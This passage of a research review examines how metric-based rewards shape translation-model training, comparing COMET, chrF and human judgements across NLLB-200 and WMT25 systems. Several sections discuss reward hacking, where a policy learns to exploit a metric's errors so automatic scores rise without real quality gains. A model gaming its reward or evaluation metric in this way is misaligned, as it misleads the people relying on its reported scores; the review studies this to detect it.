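Studies of other language tasks also find that a reward's accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to training results. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, argue that a reward must also give clearly different scores to the outputs the policy is likely to produce. They call the spread of these scores the *reward variance*, V, and prove that as V falls, the training time needed to improve by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to `V^(−1/3)`. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this lower limit is ten times higher.

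They tested the idea on a chat model with 2.8 billion parameters, using a strong reward model in place of human judges. They trained five weaker reward models and built a sixth that ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them all similar scores. After one pass through the training prompts, they compared each reward's properties with the improvement that the judge measured:

| Property of the reward | Correlation with improvement |
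|---|---|
| Variance | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own outputs | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other models' outputs | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.94 |

The negative correlations are partly due to the sixth reward, which Razin and colleagues made extreme on purpose. They don't claim that accuracy is harmful. In longer training, an inaccurate reward is more likely to lead to reward hacking.

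In GRPO, closely spaced scores amplify a metric's noise instead of shrinking the advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores.

Two other findings apply more directly to the NLLB study. First, accuracy on other models' outputs can be misleading. Among the five trained reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on such outputs (76.2%) had the lowest on the policy's own (58.7%), and the policy learned poorly from rewards of this kind. The graded test also uses translations the policy didn't produce. Second, the best reward for one policy may not be the best for another. The graded test gives each language a single score, so discriminability can't explain why Tibetan's gain falls from 3.01 to 1.33 and Turkish's rises from 0.91 to 1.80 when the model size changes.

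### Ruling out bad rewards

The idea of a minimum standard has better support outside translation. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained the same chat model with 17 different reward models. Those with low scores on their accuracy benchmark tended to give worse results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 out of 100 produced similarly good policies. They conclude that accuracy is necessary for good training but not sufficient. They also found that some high-scoring rewards worked badly when they were built from a different base model than the policy. *R-Align* (2026) similarly reports a weak correlation (0.37) between accuracy and training results among reward models with accuracies between 73% and 76%.

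If translation works the same way, the graded test is useful for rejecting bad rewards but not for ranking acceptable ones. The clearest case is Tibetan, where COMET-Kiwi's near-zero result is a good reason not to train on that metric alone. The difference between Arabic (0.964) and Turkish (0.940) is not a good reason to expect larger gains from training in Arabic.

To measure how much discriminability matters, researchers would have to keep the language and the starting policy fixed and change only the reward. The comparison suggested earlier would do this by training one policy on LaBSE, one on COMET-Kiwi and one on the hybrid reward. Tibetan is the obvious language to use, because the graded test results for LaBSE and COMET-Kiwi differ most there.

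A fourth policy should be trained on random scores, because a gain doesn't prove that the reward was informative. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes a mathematics model that improved by 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. The effect was mostly absent from other model families, and the model may have memorised some of the test problems, so NLLB-200 may not behave this way. But its adapters do have some effect on languages they weren't trained on. When Garcia-Estrada and colleagues tested them on French, Hindi and Russian, chrF++ rose by 0.34 on average, which is more than Yoruba and Belarusian gained from their own training at 1.3B.

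## Reading metric gains after training

The previous section measured the success of training by the rise in chrF++. Training studies usually report rises on several metrics and treat the agreement between them as confirmation that the translations improved. How strongly a rise supports that conclusion depends on its size and on whether the metric, or a closely related one, was used in any way in training.

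### Metrics that took part in training

When Lavie and colleagues recalculated the WMT25 system-level results without the systems that had probably been tuned on metrics, the remaining systems were mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services. The effect differed from one kind of metric to another:

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
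| COMET-Kiwi | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| MetricX-25, reference-free | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |

Scores on the learned metrics improve, while chrF and GPT-4.1 scores hardly change. The large rise for Sentinel-cand, a probe that takes only the translation as input, may come from its similarity to COMET-22. Both use the same type of encoder and were trained on WMT ratings, so a system tuned on COMET-22 would probably get inflated scores from Sentinel-cand too.

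COMET-Kiwi gains only 0.025 and stays near the bottom, so tuning seems to explain little of its poor result at WMT25.

Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, combined three learned metrics with two language models acting as judges. For English to Czech, two systems ended up with almost the same combined rank for opposite reasons:

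| System | COMET-Kiwi-XL | xCOMET-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | Combined rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laniqo | 0.643 | 0.608 | 69.9 | 8.6 |
| Claude 4 | 0.606 | 0.522 | 83.0 | 8.8 |

We would expect this pattern if Laniqo's developers had tuned it on learned metrics. The ranking doesn't show whether they did, and GPT-4.1 may simply favour translations by other large language models. Averaging the scores doesn't resolve this uncertainty, because learned metrics correlate with one another and can share the same errors. Some teams had also used the language-model judge as a reward.

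### Metric interference

*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the term *metric interference* for cases where the same or related metrics are used both to shape a system and to evaluate it. Neither of the two cases it studies involves reinforcement learning, but both show what happens to the other metrics when one influences the output.

In the first experiment, they trained a small language model, Gemma-2B, on 80,000 translation pairs from a pool of 10 million, chosen either at random or for the highest scores on one metric. For English to Chinese, the model scored 73.0 on COMET-Kiwi when the pairs were chosen by COMET-Kiwi, compared with 67.8 when they were chosen at random. COMET-22 also rose from 76.8 to 79.3 and chrF from 24.4 to 26.6, so the improvement was probably real. But the COMET-Kiwi and MetricX filters each scored best on their own metric,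 so the choice of evaluation metric affected which filter looked best.

The second experiment used *minimum Bayes risk decoding*, in which a model samples several translations and a metric picks the one most similar to the rest. The researchers sampled 20 translations per passage from Tower-v2, a language model built for translation. These are the English–Chinese results, with all scores on a scale of 0 to 100:

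| Metric that picked the translation | COMET-22 | COMET-Kiwi | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary output) | 87.22 | 81.23 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| COMET-22 | 88.38 | 81.95 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 81.65 | 74.33 | 38.91 |
| chrF | 87.15 | 81.16 | 72.78 | 43.45 |

When translations were chosen by their COMET-22 scores, COMET-Kiwi rose by 0.72, although it was not used to choose them, but chrF fell by 3.48. A researcher who reported only the two COMET scores would see both rise and find no sign of a problem.

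Pombal and colleagues also compared the metrics passage by passage. When they replaced the 7-billion-parameter Tower-v2 with the 70-billion version, without using a metric to pick translations, chrF and COMET-22 moved in the same direction on more than 70% of passages. When COMET-22 picked the smaller model's translations, the two metrics moved in the same direction on about 63% of passages, and on roughly a third COMET-22 rose while chrF fell. A minority of passages therefore caused most of the disagreement between the averages. Reading those passages would be a good way to find out which metric is wrong.

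The inflation can matter in practice. At WMT24, a version of Tower-v2 that used COMET-22 in this way ranked first in all 11 language pairs on the automatic metrics, but not in the human evaluation.

An unrelated metric isn't necessarily more accurate, though. On comparisons between that system and its WMT24 competitors, COMET-22 still had a system-level agreement of 0.828 with the human raters, against 0.822 for COMET-Kiwi and 0.596 for chrF. chrF may be biased against such systems, because choosing translations by COMET-22 can move the wording away from the reference even when the translation is good. At WMT25, however, chrF agreed with human raters better than COMET-22 did.

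Pombal and colleagues propose a correction, MINTADJUST, which learns to predict a translation's COMET-22 score from its scores on several other metrics, using systems that no metric has influenced. For a tuned system, the predicted score then replaces the actual one. With the main set of metrics, the correction made almost no difference over all pairs (0.8278 against 0.8277) and a slightly larger difference among the strongest systems (0.685 against 0.678). The best version, which used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems, reached 0.866. Researchers could apply MINTADJUST to NLLB-200 by fitting the prediction to the untrained model's translations and using it on the trained model's.

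Using a language model as the judge doesn't remove interference either. Pombal and colleagues used Prometheus 2, a language model trained to grade text, to pick Chinese–English translations. The average grade it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET-22 fell by 0.8 points and chrF by 2.8.

A model may also rate its own family too highly. The main score in *Hy-MT3* averages two judges, one of which is DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. That model also leads the translation ranking when it reasons before answering, with 94.1 against 92.1 for the runner-up, but it comes fourth with a judge from OpenAI. Without the reasoning step, it has no such lead on the main score, so favouritism is only one possible explanation.

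### COMET-22 as a check on COMET-Kiwi

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues describe COMET-22 as "fully independent" neural validation with no overlap with the reward family, but they write in a caption that it "shares architectural lineage with COMET-Kiwi". The caption is more accurate, since both metrics were trained on the same human ratings. Their encoders differ, but COMET-Kiwi's is based on XLM-RoBERTa, the encoder COMET-22 uses. The most important difference is that COMET-22 also uses a human reference translation.

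To see why this matters, suppose that training raises COMET-Kiwi by 0.04, of which half is better translation and half is error that the policy has learned to exploit. If COMET-22 shares half of that error and uses the same scale, it rises by 0.03:

`0.02 (quality) + 0.01 (shared error) = 0.03`

A third of the rise that seemed to confirm the gain then comes from errors the two metrics share. A metric with none of those errors would rise by 0.02. We don't know how much error they actually share, but it is unlikely to be zero because both metrics were trained on the same ratings.

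The paper's comparison of GRPO with training on human translations relies on COMET-22 being independent of the reward. In Japanese, three passes of training on human translations raised chrF++ more than GRPO did (1.46 against 0.86), but GRPO raised COMET-22 more (0.018 against 0.006). Garcia-Estrada and colleagues suggest that GRPO found translations that convey the meaning better. Another possible explanation is that GRPO's reward was a metric related to COMET-22. BERTScore, which compares the words of the translation and the reference using a network not trained on quality ratings, also slightly favours GRPO (0.011 against 0.007), which gives the paper's explanation some support.

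The case is weaker in Yoruba, where imitation raised chrF++ by 1.56 but lowered COMET-22 by 0.022. The researchers present this as a risk of imitation. However, COMET-22's encoder probably had no Yoruba in its training text, so the fall may be weak evidence about the quality of the translations.

BERTScore is a better second check than COMET-22, but it overlaps with chrF++ because both reward similarity to the same human reference. Across the study, gains on BERTScore and chrF++ correlate at 0.81. This is useful evidence that the output moved closer to the references in more than spelling, but it is not an independent check of the output against the source.

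### How large a gain has to be

Lavie and colleagues derived the WMT25 thresholds from pairs of competing systems, in four steps:

1. For each pair, they tested whether the human scores differed significantly, with a one-sided paired t-test at p < 0.05.
2. They recorded the difference between the two systems' average metric scores.
3. Over all the pairs from 14 language pairs, they fitted a curve for the probability of a significant human difference at each size of metric difference. The curve can rise or stay level but never fall.
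4. They found the metric difference at which the curve reaches 80%.

For chrF, this gives 2.8. With the metric's own scores in place of the human ones, the same procedure gives only 0.66.

A significance test on a metric indicates only whether the difference in scores would probably persist with other test sentences. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, show that adding sentences leaves the average difference about the same while the p-value keeps falling. A large enough test set can therefore make a tiny difference statistically significant.

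They also produced thresholds of their own, from a private Microsoft collection of 6,530 system pairs in 94 languages. Their measure is *accuracy*, the share of pairs that the metric and the human raters put in the same order. They grouped pairs with similar metric differences, calculated the accuracy of each group, and fitted the curve

`accuracy = φ₁ / (1 + e^(−φ₂x))`

Here x is the metric difference, φ₁ is the highest accuracy the metric can reach, and φ₂ controls how quickly accuracy rises to that maximum. chrF never reaches 95% accuracy, however large the difference. The table shows the COMET figures converted to the 0-to-1 scale.

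| Metric | WMT25: 80% chance of a significant human difference | Microsoft data: 80% accuracy | Microsoft data: 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| chrF | 2.8 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET-22 | 0.017 | 0.0056 | 0.0094 |
| COMET-Kiwi | 0.048 | 0.0053 | 0.0085 |

The WMT25 criterion is stricter because it requires the human difference to be significant as well as in the right direction. That can't fully explain the higher thresholds, since the threshold is nine times as high for COMET-Kiwi but less than twice as high for chrF. COMET-Kiwi was the most accurate of ten metrics on the Microsoft data, where it ordered 81.5% of all pairs correctly, and Kocmi and colleagues recommended it as the main metric for evaluation. At WMT25 its accuracy was 51.5%. A threshold is less reliable the more the systems it is applied to differ from those it was derived from.

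One statistically significant difference in the NLLB study may not mean much. With 1,000 training sentences, GRPO beat imitation on Basque by 0.26 chrF++ (p = 0.019). On the Microsoft curve for chrF, a difference of 0.26 corresponds to an accuracy of about 53%, barely above chance.

### The 26 results

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues report 26 results for their main runs, one for each of 13 languages at two model sizes. We can compare each gain with the WMT25 thresholds of 2.8 for chrF and 0.017 for COMET-22. The paper gives no COMET-Kiwi gains, which would be the least informative in any case. These six results pass at least one threshold:

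| Language and model size | chrF++ gain | COMET-22 gain | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese, 1.3B | +5.03 | +0.086 | Both |
| Traditional Chinese, 600M | +3.94 | +0.092 | Both |
| Tibetan, 600M | +3.01 | +0.004 | chrF++ only |
| Simplified Chinese, 600M | +1.73 | +0.034 | COMET-22 only |
| Simplified Chinese, 1.3B | +1.12 | +0.027 | COMET-22 only |
| Japanese, 600M | +0.49 | +0.018 | COMET-22 only |

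Three results pass on chrF++ and five pass on COMET-22, but only Traditional Chinese passes on both. By contrast, 18 of the 26 gains exceed 0.66, the chrF difference that is usually significant on the metric itself.

The Microsoft thresholds are easier to meet. At 80% accuracy, six results pass on both metrics: Traditional Chinese and Basque at both sizes, Swahili at 1.3B and Simplified Chinese at 600M. At 90%, only Traditional Chinese still passes.

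COMET-22 is of little use for Tibetan, which was probably missing from its encoder's training text. The score does depend on some property of the Tibetan output, because imitation raised it by 0.068 while raising chrF++ slightly less than GRPO did. We would need someone who reads Tibetan to tell whether that property is translation quality.

A few results are so close to a threshold that whether they pass depends on which figures are used. In the paper's other set of figures for the smaller model, Basque gains 2.93 and would pass on chrF++. In the longer runs on news sentences, Basque at 600M (2.81) and Swahili at 1.3B (3.00) pass on chrF++, while Tibetan falls short at 2.47. Traditional Chinese is again the only language to pass on both metrics.

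Garcia-Estrada and colleagues also tested the news-trained models on NTREX-128, a set of 1,997 news sentences. chrF++ rose by more than 2.8 only for the same three combinations of language and model size as in the main runs: Traditional Chinese at both sizes (3.74 and 5.22) and Tibetan at 600M (3.39). Other gains did not carry over. The smaller Swahili model gained 2.22 on FLORES-200 but lost 0.09 on NTREX-128, so even a two-point gain can be specific to one test set.

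### How well the thresholds fit this study

The WMT25 threshold is for chrF, but the study reports chrF++. Standard chrF uses character sequences of six lengths, and chrF++ adds word sequences of two lengths. In Chinese, Japanese and Tibetan the word part contributes almost nothing, so chrF++ should move by roughly six eighths as much as chrF. Lowering the threshold from 2.8 to about 2.1 to account for this would not let any further result in those languages pass, since the next largest gain is 1.73.

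It's also unclear whether a one-point gain reflects the same improvement in quality at every baseline score. Kocmi and colleagues raised this question about BLEU but did not have the data to answer it. The problem could be serious in the NLLB study, where baselines range from 13.9 for Traditional Chinese to 59.0 for Swahili.

Both sets of thresholds combine data from many languages. Kocmi and colleagues found that chrF's accuracy followed a different curve for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, so the chrF threshold is least reliable for some of the most important languages in the table. Learned metrics have a similar problem. *XQ-MEval* reports that metrics give equally good translations different scores depending on the language, so a single threshold may be too strict for one language and too lenient for another.

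Garcia-Estrada and colleagues may also have used chrF++ during training to choose the best saved copy of each model. If so, they picked the highest of about 60 noisy measurements in a 3,000-step run, each covering only 100 sentences. If those sentences also came from the final test set, the reported gains are slightly too high.

The largest mismatch is that the WMT25 thresholds come from pairs of systems by different teams, while the NLLB study compares a model with a retrained version of itself. On the Microsoft data, a gain of 2 BLEU had an accuracy of about 90% when one system was an improved version of the other, and about 55% when the systems were unrelated. chrF also did better on related systems. A threshold of 2.8 may therefore be too strict for chrF++, and readers might well notice Basque's gains of about 2.5 points. The COMET-22 threshold is probably too lenient, because the improved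 systems in the Microsoft data, unlike the retrained NLLB model, had not trained on a close relative of COMET-22, as far as anyone reports.

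## Asking people which translations are better

The most direct way to check a reward is to show people translations from before and after training and ask which they prefer. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues did this on a small scale, using the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200 and 50 FLORES-200 sentences for each of four target languages. One bilingual annotator saw each source sentence with both translations in random order, without knowing which model had produced which, and chose the better one or declared a tie.

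| Language | chrF++ gain | Trained better | Untrained better | Tie | Trained model's share of untied pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional Chinese | +3.94 | 68% | 8% | 24% | 34 of 38 (76–96%) |
| Bengali | +1.98 | 20% | 31% | 49% | 9 of 23 (22–59%) |
| Turkish | +0.91 | 42% | 42% | 16% | 21 of 42 (36–64%) |
| Polish | +0.41 | 35% | 41% | 24% | 16 of 35 (30–62%) |

(The counts in the last column follow from the published percentages, and the brackets give 95% intervals. Five Bengali answers and four Polish ones are missing.)

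The preference in Traditional Chinese is very unlikely to be due to chance. In the other three languages the annotators did not favour the trained model, but the intervals are wide enough to include a fairly strong preference either way.

### The perceptibility threshold

Garcia-Estrada and colleagues conclude that people notice a gain of nearly four chrF++ points but not gains below two, which they call a "perceptibility threshold". Only one of their languages, Traditional Chinese, had a gain above this threshold, so anything else unusual about that language could also explain the result.

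Script may be one reason the annotator preferred the trained model's translations. The researchers report that the untrained model mixes Traditional and Simplified characters. A reader of Traditional Chinese would notice the wrong characters immediately, and could prefer the trained model's output for that reason alone. Fixing the script is a real improvement for users, but a conversion program could do most of it without any training. The researchers could separate the effect of script from other improvements in translation by converting both translations to Traditional characters before showing them to the annotator.

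They also left out Basque and Tibetan, the languages that would have helped most to locate a threshold. At this model size, Basque gained 2.44 points and Tibetan 3.01, both between the gains for Bengali and Traditional Chinese.

COMET-22 separates the four languages even more sharply than chrF++ does. It rose by 0.092 in Traditional Chinese and by at most 0.004 in the others, so the annotators' answers support a threshold on COMET-22 as well as they support one on chrF++. The Bengali annotator failed to confirm a gain in chrF++, while COMET-22 hardly changed. This weakens the paper's explanation for Bengali, that metrics in the COMET family respond to surface fluency that people care less about.

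The paper claims that people usually can't perceive gains below two chrF++ points, citing *Accurate Evaluation of Segment-Level Machine Translation Metrics* (Graham, Baldwin and Mathur, 2015). That study can't have measured a threshold for chrF++, which only appeared in 2017. The WMT25 estimate of 2.8 chrF points is better evidence that people often miss small gains, but it is one point on a curve, where the chance of noticing a gain rises with its size. A sharp threshold also seems unlikely because detecting a preference depends on how many sentences are compared. If people prefer the trained model 55% of the time, a study with 50 sentences will probably miss it and one with 1,000 will probably find it.

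### How many pairs a comparison needs

The researchers dropped the ties and tested whether the trained model won more than half of the remaining pairs, with a 5% risk of a false positive. In Turkish, the model needed to win at least 27 of the 42 untied pairs to pass. If the annotator truly preferred its translations 60% of the time, it would pass only about one time in three. In Bengali, with 23 untied pairs, the chance would be about one in four.

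The number of untied pairs needed to detect a true preference p four times out of five is roughly

`n = ((1.645 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²`

where 1.645 comes from the 5% risk of a false positive and 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection. For p = 0.60, n is about 150. At the Turkish rate of ties, that would take about 180 sentences, and at the Bengali rate nearly 300. For p = 0.55, n rises to more than 600.

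Combining the three languages gives a more informative sample of 100 untied pairs, of which the trained model won 46. If its true share were 60% in all three languages, a total this low would occur less than once in 200 studies. The three annotators therefore probably had, on average, little or no preference for the trained model in these languages.

The test was also one-sided, so it could not have shown that training made the translations worse. The untrained model won 14 of the 23 untied pairs in Bengali, which would not be significant even in a two-sided test. The researchers take the near-even results in Turkish and Polish as a sign that training isn't harming quality. That is a reasonable guess, but the Polish interval extends down to 30%.

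They acknowledge most of these limits. They call the study a "frugal validation exercise" and say it is too small to support strong conclusions about the smaller gains.

### COMET-Kiwi in place of human preferences

The best human evidence for COMET-Kiwi as a training signal comes from a different training method. Uhlig, Wuebker and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-lingual Human-Preference Alignment for Neural Machine Translation with Direct Quality Optimization*, worked with a 500-million-parameter NVIDIA model that translates English into 30 languages. Their method, Direct Quality Optimization (DQO), has four steps:

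1. Take 8,000 English sentences and assign each one a target language: Chinese, German, Hindi, Russian or Spanish.
2. Sample 64 translations of each sentence, and add the one that the model produces when it always picks the most probable next word.
3. Score them all with COMET-Kiwi. The highest-scoring translation becomes the preferred one, and a random translation that scores at least 0.005 lower becomes the rejected one.
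4. Train the model on these pairs, then repeat the whole procedure with new sentences, for five rounds in total.

The training step is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common way to train language models on human preferences. Its loss for one pair is

`L = −log σ(β [log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l))])`

Here π(w) and π(l) are the probabilities of the preferred and rejected translations under the current model, and π₀ is the same for the original model. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set to 0.5, controls how strongly the loss responds to changes from the original model. The loss falls when the preferred translation gains probability relative to the rejected one.

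As in GRPO, the size of the COMET-Kiwi difference has little influence, since a pair of translations whose scores differ by 0.01 counts as much as one whose scores differ by 0.2. But the minimum gap of 0.005 excludes pairs with the smallest differences, which GRPO would magnify.

Professional translators used MQM to mark errors in 100 Japanese and 100 Lithuanian segments. DQO training had not included either language or any close relative of either.

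| | Japanese before | Japanese after | Lithuanian before | Lithuanian after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM penalty per segment | 6.26 | 5.22 | 6.40 | 5.03 |
| Major errors per segment | 1.15 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Minor errors per segment | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The penalty fell by 17% in Japanese (p = 0.012) and 21% in Lithuanian (p = 0.001). Over a third of the Lithuanian reduction came from two segments, because the number of segments too garbled to count as translations fell from three to one and each adds 25 points to the penalty. But major errors also became rarer in both languages, so the improvement doesn't depend entirely on those two segments.

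On the full test set, COMET-Kiwi rose by only 0.008 in Japanese and 0.015 in Lithuanian, both less than a third of the WMT25 threshold of 0.048. COMET-22 rose by 0.010 and 0.017. Professionals can evidently confirm gains this small when they compare a model with its retrained version and mark the errors. NLLB-200 gained 0.018 on COMET-22 in Japanese, more than either of those COMET-22 gains, but only 0.49 on chrF++. Japanese would have been a good language to include in the preference study.

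Uhlig and colleagues chose languages outside the training set to see whether improvements would carry over, and found that they did. In Latvian, the model began adapting foreign names to the local spelling much more consistently, for example changing "Carolyn Wilson" to "Karolīna Vilsona". It must already have been able to do this, because training on the five other languages could not have taught it Latvian spelling.

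But this choice leaves out the languages where reward hacking is most likely. The model was optimised on COMET-Kiwi's scores in five languages, and nobody rated its output in any of them. Hindi looks the most suspicious because it was the only one of the 30 languages in which BLEU fell. BLEU dropped by 0.4 on both test sets, while all three neural metrics rose, including COMET-22 by 0.022. The paper also doesn't report how many translators took part or how well they agreed.

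### Automatic and human rankings at WMT25

In 2016, Google added a reinforcement-learning stage to the training of its neural translation system, using a reward related to BLEU. BLEU scores rose, but human raters saw no matching improvement.

WMT25 offers a much larger comparison. Its organisers first ranked systems by automatic metrics, then had people rate the leading ones. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports both rankings for 16 translation directions. For 14 of these, the automatic ranking, called AutoRank, combines learned metrics with language-model judges, but it leaves out COMET-Kiwi for English to Italian, which had no human reference. For the other two, into Bhojpuri and Maasai, it uses only chrF++.

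The clearest case is Shy-hunyuan-MT, a 7-billion-parameter system that Tencent trained with GRPO on a reward combining XCOMET-XXL with GEMBA ratings by the language model DeepSeek-V3. AutoRank includes a smaller version of XCOMET and uses GEMBA with two other language models, so more than half of AutoRank's components are closely related to the reward.

The next table gives each system's average rank among the machine systems that people rated, across the 14 directions. The averages are calculated from the published scores, and tied systems share a rank.

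| System | Use of metrics | Average place on AutoRank | Average place with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | GRPO reward | 1.0 | 4.2 |
| CommandA-WMT | Choosing the output | 5.9 | 8.3 |
| GemTrans | Reinforcement learning reward | 8.0 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None known | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | None known | 4.7 | 3.8 |
| Claude 4 | None known | 10.5 | 6.1 |

All three metric-tuned systems rank lower with human judges than on AutoRank, and all three general-purpose models rank higher. The pattern holds when Egyptian Arabic, for which many systems wrote the wrong variety of Arabic, is excluded. However, ranks are relative, so when AutoRank ranks one system too high, it pushes others down. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that metric rewards may explain Shy-hunyuan-MT's drop, and they note similar shifts in other systems that used metrics in training or to choose their output.

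In the human evaluation, Shy-hunyuan-MT was still among the top five machine systems in 12 of the 14 directions and had the best score of any machine system for English to Korean. It was also the best system in the track for openly licensed models of up to 20 billion parameters, winning 10 directions. Training on metrics therefore inflated its automatic scores but didn't stop it from becoming a strong translation system.

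In Egyptian Arabic, AutoRank put Shy-hunyuan-MT first, but human raters gave it 3.2 out of 100. In Bhojpuri, raters gave it 1.7, and AutoRank put it second from last among the systems they rated. AutoRank used only chrF++ for Bhojpuri, and this simple comparison with a human reference detected the kind of failure that the learned metrics did not detect in Arabic.

Algharb also used GRPO, but it ranked higher with human raters than on AutoRank in several directions. For English to Chinese, it came fourth on AutoRank and first when people rated it. Its summary doesn't name the reward.

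### The same model before and after tuning

Rankings of unrelated systems can't show whether tuning helped. For that, we can use the four metric-tuned systems whose base models people also rated, leaving out Bhojpuri and Maasai:

| Base model | Tuned system | Directions with both | Better on AutoRank | Better with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | CommandA-WMT | 7 | 7 | 5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | GemTrans | 5 | 5 | 4 |
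| Gemma 3 12B | UvA-MT | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| EuroLLM-9B | Laniqo | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AutoRank improved in all 18 comparisons and the human score in 14, so a better automatic rank usually came with a better human score. The size of the change was a much less reliable guide. These are some of the comparisons, with human scores from 0 to 100 and lower AutoRank values being better:

| Tuned system and direction | AutoRank before and after | Human score before and after |
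|---|---|---|
| UvA-MT, English to Italian | 15.5 → 5.3 | 53.6 → 71.8 |
| Laniqo, English to Italian | 15.2 → 7.6 | 56.6 → 53.4 |
| CommandA-WMT, English to Czech | 8.8 → 3.6 | 76.4 → 82.6 |
| GemTrans, English to Czech | 9.2 → 5.1 | 75.6 → 73.2 |
| GemTrans, English to Russian | 8.9 → 5.1 | 61.7 → 62.5 |
| CommandA-WMT, English to Egyptian Arabic | 8.6 → 4.1 | 74.0 → 34.6 |

The Laniqo result is a warning about large automatic gains. Its AutoRank value halved, but people found it worse than the untuned model.

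UvA-MT is the most relevant to COMET-Kiwi. Its developers had GPT-4o-mini produce several translations of each text, chose the best with a very large version of COMET-Kiwi, and trained Gemma to imitate them. People preferred the trained Gemma to the original in every translation direction where both were rated. However, much of the improvement could come from GPT-4o-mini, and the training used the source texts of the WMT test itself.

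None of the four comparisons isolates the effect of the metric, because each team also changed the training data, the decoding or both. Command A was one of AutoRank's two language-model judges, and may have been biased towards a system built on it.

Of the four, GemTrans is closest to the NLLB study in its use of reinforcement learning. Its developers at Google found that changing the mix of rewards could make the translations more literal or more creative. They submitted the creative version as their main entry because they expected people to prefer it, even if it was somewhat less accurate. The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a later Google system trained in a similar way. Its rewards included MetricX without a reference, a general-purpose reward model, and AutoMQM, which marks individual errors. The error marks let training penalise particular words, whereas the NLLB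 study gives every word of a translation the same advantage.

### Designing a larger comparison

A larger study of NLLB-200 could fix most of the problems with the first one at a modest cost.

About 200 untied pairs per language would be enough to detect a 60% preference four times out of five with a two-sided test, which can also show if translations got worse. Getting that many would take roughly 230 to 380 sentences per language, depending on how often raters judge the two translations equal. The researchers should fix the number of sentences before anyone sees the results.

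*Annotators.* Several people should take part, but most sentences need only one of them. Suppose the trained model's translation is truly better in 70% of pairs, and an annotator picks the wrong one 20% of the time. The observed preference is then

`0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62`

and the formula above gives about 105 pairs. With three annotators per pair and a majority vote, the observed preference rises to about 66% and 60 pairs are enough, but those 60 pairs take 180 judgements. New sentences are therefore a better use of the annotators' time than repeated ones. Some overlap is still necessary to measure agreement. At WMT25, every annotator in a language completed one identical task for this purpose. The correlation between annotators on it was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, compared with 0.69 for Icelandic, so a single annotator's taste could easily decide a small study.

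The study should report ties as a result, because a reader seeing no difference in half of the Bengali pairs is evidence about the size of the gain. A simple summary is the share of all pairs that the trained model wins minus the share it loses. This gives +60 percentage points for Traditional Chinese, 0 for Turkish, −7 for Polish and −11 for Bengali. Pairs with identical translations can count as ties without anyone reading them.

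Annotators need to know how to treat a translation in the wrong script. A researcher re-examined WMT25's Serbian translations in Latin letters and found that annotators had marked every word in some passages as an error, with scores anywhere from 10 to 90. For Traditional Chinese, the study could collect judgements both on the original output and after converting both translations to the same script.

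Preferences don't show whether training reduced mistranslations or only made the text smoother, so professionals should also mark errors in a subset of perhaps 100 sentences, as they did for DQO. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (2021) similarly uses MQM with nine professional translators for its main results and cheaper overall scores for its side experiments. At 34 seconds per translation, ESA on both versions of 100 sentences would take about two hours.

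A test for a threshold should stay within one language, so that differences in language or script don't affect the results. Copies of the policy saved during training could provide gains of about 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.4 chrF++ points in Basque. Annotators would compare each copy's translations with the untrained model's, which would show how preference grows with the metric. Adding the model trained to imitate human translations would show whether readers value a chrF++ point gained from the reward as much as one gained from human examples.
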